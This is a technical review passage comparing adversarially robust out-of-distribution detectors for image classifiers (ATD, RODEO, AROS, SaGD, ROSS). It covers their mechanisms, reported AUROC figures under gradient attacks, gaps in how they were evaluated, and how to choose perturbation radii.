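*Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2024) introduced AROS and compared it with RODEO, which generates outliers to suit the ID data. Li and colleagues (2025) proposed SaGD, a sharpness-aware geometric defence. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) introduced ROSS.

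The table gives AUROCs for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The protocols differ too much to rank the methods by these figures.

| Method | OOD images | Clean | Attacked | Images altered | PGD steps | Attack aimed at the detector's own score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATD | Eight datasets | 94.3 | 69.3 | Both | 100 | Yes |
| RODEO | CIFAR-100 | 75.6 | 37.8 | Both | 1,000 | Yes |
| AROS | CIFAR-100 | 88.2 | 80.1 | Both | 1,000 | Yes |
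| SaGD | Six datasets | 95.8 | 94.7 | Both | 10 | Probably not |
| ROSS | Six datasets | 86.6 | 58.8 | OOD | 40 | No |

ATD has had the most outside testing. Li and colleagues measured its clean AUROC on CIFAR-10 at 94.2, close to the original 94.3. Mirzaei and Mathis also re-ran it, but the ATD paper's acknowledgements mention discussions with Mirzaei, so the two groups are not fully independent. The RODEO figures come from Mirzaei and Mathis's tests. Those for AROS, SaGD and ROSS come from the methods' own developers and still need independent confirmation.

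### AROS: returning to a stable point

AROS tries to undo the effect of an attack inside the network. It uses a neural ordinary differential equation, a layer that moves a feature vector z along a path:

dz/dt = h(z)

Here h is a learned function that gives the direction and speed of movement. A point where h(z) = 0 is an equilibrium, since a vector placed there doesn't move. The equilibrium is asymptotically stable if vectors that start close to it stay close and converge to it.

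In one dimension, dz/dt = −2(z − 3) has a stable equilibrium at 3. If an attack moves the starting point from 3 to 3.5, the error shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.07 after one unit of time. In several dimensions, small errors decay to zero if all eigenvalues of the matrix of derivatives of h have negative real parts. This is guaranteed when each diagonal entry is negative and larger in size than the other entries in its row combined, as in the matrix with rows (−3, 1) and (1, −2).

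Training works as follows.

1. Adversarially train a classifier on ID images and remove its last layer.
2. Fit a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class, and sample points where its density is very low. These serve as fake outliers, so AROS needs no outlier images.
3. Train the differential equation and a final two-class layer to separate ID features from fake outliers. Extra loss terms encourage the features to start near an equilibrium and the derivatives to meet the stability condition.

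Mirzaei and Mathis use orthogonal weights in the final layer to keep the ID and OOD equilibria far apart. This layer's probability for the outlier class determines the detection score.

The stability theorem does not guarantee worst-case detection. It applies to small movements around an equilibrium but does not bound how far a change of 8/255 in the image can move the features. Training encourages the stability condition but cannot ensure that it holds around every test image.

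The evidence for AROS is therefore empirical. Mirzaei and Mathis ran PGD against the detection score for 1,000 steps from ten random starts. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, the AUROC was 74.3 on clean inputs and 67.0 under attack. They also used AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, and Adaptive AutoAttack, a variant that adjusts its search during the attack. AutoAttack lowered AROS's CIFAR-10 result from 80.1 to 78.9, and Adaptive AutoAttack lowered it to 76.4.

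The stability loss accounts for most of the gain. Replacing it with an ordinary classification loss reduced the AUROC under attack from 80.1 to 17.6. With the stability loss but a non-robust underlying classifier, the AUROC was still 56.7.

That last result is surprising, given that ATD fell to 2.9 with ordinary features, although on different OOD datasets. The stable layer may cancel large movements in the features. It could also mask the gradient, because if many nearby starting points lead to almost the same output, the gradient gives little information about which direction to attack. AutoAttack's standard version includes the gradient-free Square Attack, which makes severe masking less likely. A more direct check would be to start an attack on AROS from images that fool the version without the stability loss.

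AROS also withstands attacks better than its rivals at a practical threshold, but it is still far from dependable. When set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, it also accepted 39.3% of the OOD images, from CIFAR-100, without an attack and 45.2% with one. Under attack, RODEO accepted 81.3% and ATD 86.2%.

### The sharpness-aware geometric defence

Li and colleagues start from a problem with training. Adversarial examples make the loss change sharply as the network's parameters change, so training can settle on parameters that work poorly after a slight shift. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for parameters whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. For parameters θ, a learning rate η and a small distance ρ, one update is

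θ′ = θ − η · ∇L( θ + ρ · ∇L(θ) / ‖∇L(θ)‖ )

The program first moves the parameters a short way in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original parameters.

SaGD adapts this rule to curved spaces. Its network places image features both on a sphere, where images of a class gather around a common point, and in a hyperbolic space, which suits hierarchical data. SaGD uses no outlier data and trains on ID images perturbed by Jitter, an attack that adds noise to the loss it tries to increase. The detector measures how far an image's features lie from those of its k-th nearest training image.

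The reported AUROC on CIFAR-10 stayed very high, falling only from 95.8 to 94.7 under PGD and to 93.0 under AutoAttack. Most of the average robustness came from the Jitter training. Removing it lowered the average AUROC from 94.8 to 80.4, whereas removing the sharpness-aware step lowered it only to 94.5. That step did help at a practical threshold, reducing the average FPR95 from 32.4% to 27.7%.

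But these figures probably don't measure the worst case. On CIFAR-100, SaGD's AUROC rose from 87.3 to 88.1 under PGD. An attack that targeted the detection score and kept the most damaging image it found could not have raised AUROC. The attacks came from a general toolbox, and Li and colleagues do not describe adapting them to SaGD's nearest-neighbour distance.

Their results for other detectors suggest the same thing. An undefended detector based on the entropy of the class probabilities kept an AUROC of 48.0 on CIFAR-10 under PGD. In Azizmalayeri and colleagues' tests at the same radius, the AUROC of a detector based on the highest softmax probability of an undefended vision transformer fell to 0.2. ATD also scored higher under a 1,000-step version of Auto-PGD (85.4) than under ordinary 10-step PGD (79.6). These results would make sense if the attacks were designed to change the predicted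 class, as in the original OSAD evaluation. SaGD may be robust, but showing that would require an attack on the distance it uses as its score.

### ROSS: smoothing an existing score

ROSS needs no retraining. It makes 25 copies of each image, adds different Gaussian noise to each and computes an existing detection score for every copy. The median of these scores, m, replaces the original score. ROSS also measures how much the scores vary by computing their median absolute deviation, d. If five copies have scores of 4, 5, 5.5, 6 and 9, the median is 5.5. The distances from it are 1.5, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 3.5, and d is the median of these distances, 0.5.

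Stoica and colleagues expect scores to vary more around OOD images, so they reward stability. But some OOD images have scores that are low and stable, and these should get no reward. The final score is therefore

s(x) = min(m, c) + max(0, m − c) · (1 + λ/d)

The cutoff c is the value that 95% of held-out ID images exceed. λ is 0.05. Suppose c is 0.5 and two images both have a median of 0.8. If d is 0.01 for the first image and 0.05 for the second, their final scores are 2.3 and 1.1. An image with a median of 0.4, which is below the cutoff, keeps its score of 0.4 however stable it is.

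The bonus reorders the images above the cutoff but never moves an image across it. A detector with its threshold at c would accept the same images with or without the bonus, so at that threshold any robustness must come from the median.

The best results on CIFAR-10 used fDBD, a score based on the distance to the classifier's decision boundaries. ROSS raised fDBD's AUROC from 17.9 to 58.8 when OOD images were altered by up to 8/255, and from 35.5 to 59.1 when ID images were altered instead. This consistency is an advantage over PRO, an earlier method that first shifts each test image to lower its score. Combined with a score called GEN, PRO reached an AUROC of 56.0 when the attack lowered ID scores but only 10.5 when it raised OOD scores.

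ROSS still accepted 82% of the altered OOD images at the usual threshold on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC with GEN fell from 69.8 to 43.9.

Adding more noise lowers the clean AUROC but, up to a point, raises the AUROC under attack. On CIFAR-10 with GEN, a standard deviation of 0.025 gave an AUROC of 91.2 on clean images and 18.9 under attack. At 0.1, the level in the main tests, the figures were 84.7 and 54.3. At 0.25, they were 58.8 and 50.5, so the detector was hardly useful even without an attack. Processing the 25 copies adds little time because a graphics card can handle them all at once. The time per image rose from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds.

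In the main tests, the attack targeted the original score of a single image, but ROSS uses the median score over noisy copies. At a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image typically has an l2 norm of about 5.5, while the attack can change the image by at most 1.74. A change that raises the clean image's score may therefore have little effect on the scores of the noisy copies, which lie much farther from the clean image.

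Stoica and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which averages gradients over random copies. With five copies at 4/255, the AUROC was about three points higher than under the standard attack. They argue that the averaged gradient is too noisy to help. But because the adaptive attack did worse than the non-adaptive one, it probably did not find the worst case. An attacker could use more copies, or start from the image that the standard attack found and keep whichever image scores higher. Stoica and colleagues present ROSS as an easily added first line of defence and accept that adversarially trained detectors may be better against stronger attacks.

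### Results on different kinds of outliers

An average over several OOD datasets can hide large differences between them. Mirzaei and Mathis tested ATD, RODEO and AROS on each dataset separately, with the attack altering both ID and OOD images. The attack radius was 8/255 for small images and 4/255 for large ones. The table gives the AUROC before and after the attack.

| ID images | OOD images | ATD | RODEO | AROS |
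|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 82.0 → 37.1 | 75.6 → 37.8 | 88.2 → 80.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 87.9 → 39.0 | 83.0 → 38.2 | 93.0 → 86.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes | 92.5 → 59.8 | 96.2 → 70.2 | 90.8 → 83.5 |
| Six CIFAR-10 classes | The other four | 49.0 → 32.4 | 79.6 → 62.7 | 78.8 → 69.5 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Textures | 74.2 → 15.7 | 71.3 → 19.4 | 78.3 → 69.2 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Plants and animals (iNaturalist) | 72.5 → 12.6 | 72.7 → 15.0 | 84.6 → 75.3 |

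ATD's original average of 69.3 is therefore a poor guide to its performance on a difficult dataset. Mirzaei and Mathis attribute the gap to easy datasets in the average, such as handwritten digits, which look very different from CIFAR-10.

But similarity to the ID classes doesn't fully explain these results. House numbers look less like CIFAR-10 than CIFAR-100 images do, yet ATD and RODEO did about equally badly on both. They did much better on scenes, possibly because scenes resemble the photographs used in their training more than house numbers do. Azizmalayeri and colleagues make a similar point about ALOE, arguing that training on outliers works only when those outliers are a close proxy for the OOD images.

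Splitting CIFAR-10 into six ID classes and four OOD classes tests this dependence particularly clearly, because both groups of images come from the same collection and a detector cannot rely on differences in image style. Even without an attack, ATD was at chance and ALOE's AUROC was 52.4. RODEO, whose outliers are meant to suit the ID data, scored 79.6 without an attack and 62.7 under attack.

AROS depends much less on the choice of outliers. Adding real outlier data to its fake features raised its AUROC under attack on CIFAR-100 images only from 80.1 to 81.6. If AROS's figures hold under stronger attacks, there would be less reason to think that robust detection needs a large collection of outlier photographs.

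The older approach does worse on ImageNet. ATD and RODEO scored below 20 on all five OOD datasets, even though the attack radius was half that used on CIFAR. RATIO did far better on restricted ImageNet in Augustin and colleagues' tests, but that task was probably easier, and the attack altered only OOD images. The ATD and RODEO results may also be too low, since their developers might have chosen better settings for large images. Stoica and colleagues tested ROSS on ImageNet only without an attack, and its average AUROC was 84.2.

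These comparisons all use images. The images least like everyday photographs came from ADNI, a medical imaging dataset, with some classes used as ID and the rest as OOD. Under attack, AROS's AUROC fell from 80.9 to 61.7, and RODEO's from 75.5 to 24.6. This is evidence that the weakness extends to medical images, but it is little evidence about text, where attackers replace words. A pixel radius has no direct equivalent in text, so a comparable test would first need its own definition of a small change.

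### When does an altered outlier stop being one?

Larger radii make an attack stronger, but they can also turn an outlier into an image that the detector should accept.

Augustin and colleagues doubted the value of robustness beyond an l2 radius of 1.0. They used their robust classifiers to change images within radii from 0.5 to 3 so that the probability of a chosen class rose. On CIFAR-10, cats gained pointed ears, deer gained antlers, and cars and trucks gained wheels. These features already appeared at a radius of 1.0.

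They also altered OOD images in this way. RATIO's confidence usually became high only after recognisable features of the class had appeared, whereas the ID-only adversarially trained classifier and JEM often gave high confidence before any strong features were visible. High confidence without such features is plainly an error, but AUROC also counts high confidence as a failure when the features are present and the score may be partly or entirely correct.

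If an attack can turn some OOD images into convincing ID images, even a perfect detector cannot reach a worst-case AUROC of 100. Suppose that an attacker can do this to 5% of the OOD images at some perturbation radius. A perfect detector would score those images like any other ID images, so it would rank them correctly in only half of their pairs with ID images, and its worst-case AUROC would be 97.5. A detector that reached 100 would have to reject some images that now belong to an ID class.

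The common l∞ radius of 8/255 allows an l2 change of up to 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image, well beyond 1.0, but it limits how much each value can change. An attacker with an l2 radius of 1.0 could draw part of a wheel by shifting 100 values by 0.1 each. Under the l∞ limit, those values could shift by only 0.031 each, a combined l2 change of 0.31. The attacker would have to spread any further change over the rest of the image, where it might add texture more easily than a distinct shape. Augustin and colleagues' result therefore doesn't establish that 8/255 is too large.

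Azizmalayeri and colleagues report that changes of 8/255 leave the meaning of an image intact, but the result of such a check depends on the model used to choose the changes. What looks like faint noise can make an ordinary classifier fully confident, so images altered using one may make almost any size of change seem safe. A robust classifier is better suited to this check because raising its confidence tends to require adding visible features.

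The right radius also depends on the pair of classes. A CIFAR-100 wolf probably needs less change than a house number to pass as a CIFAR-10 dog. If the attacker can alter ID images too, it can also make the dog look more like the wolf, and the two images may match after each has changed by only half the distance between them. A radius that is reasonable for house numbers could therefore be too large for closely related classes, especially when both images are altered.

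Researchers could choose a radius by altering OOD images with several robust models and asking people which ones now belong to an ID class. They could then test and report results at several radii where people still say that nearly all of the images don't belong to an ID class. They would have to repeat the check for large images, where halving the l∞ radius to 4/255 does not make the total change small. At 224 × 224 pixels, that radius still allows an l2 change of about 6.1, close to the 7 that Augustin and colleagues used.
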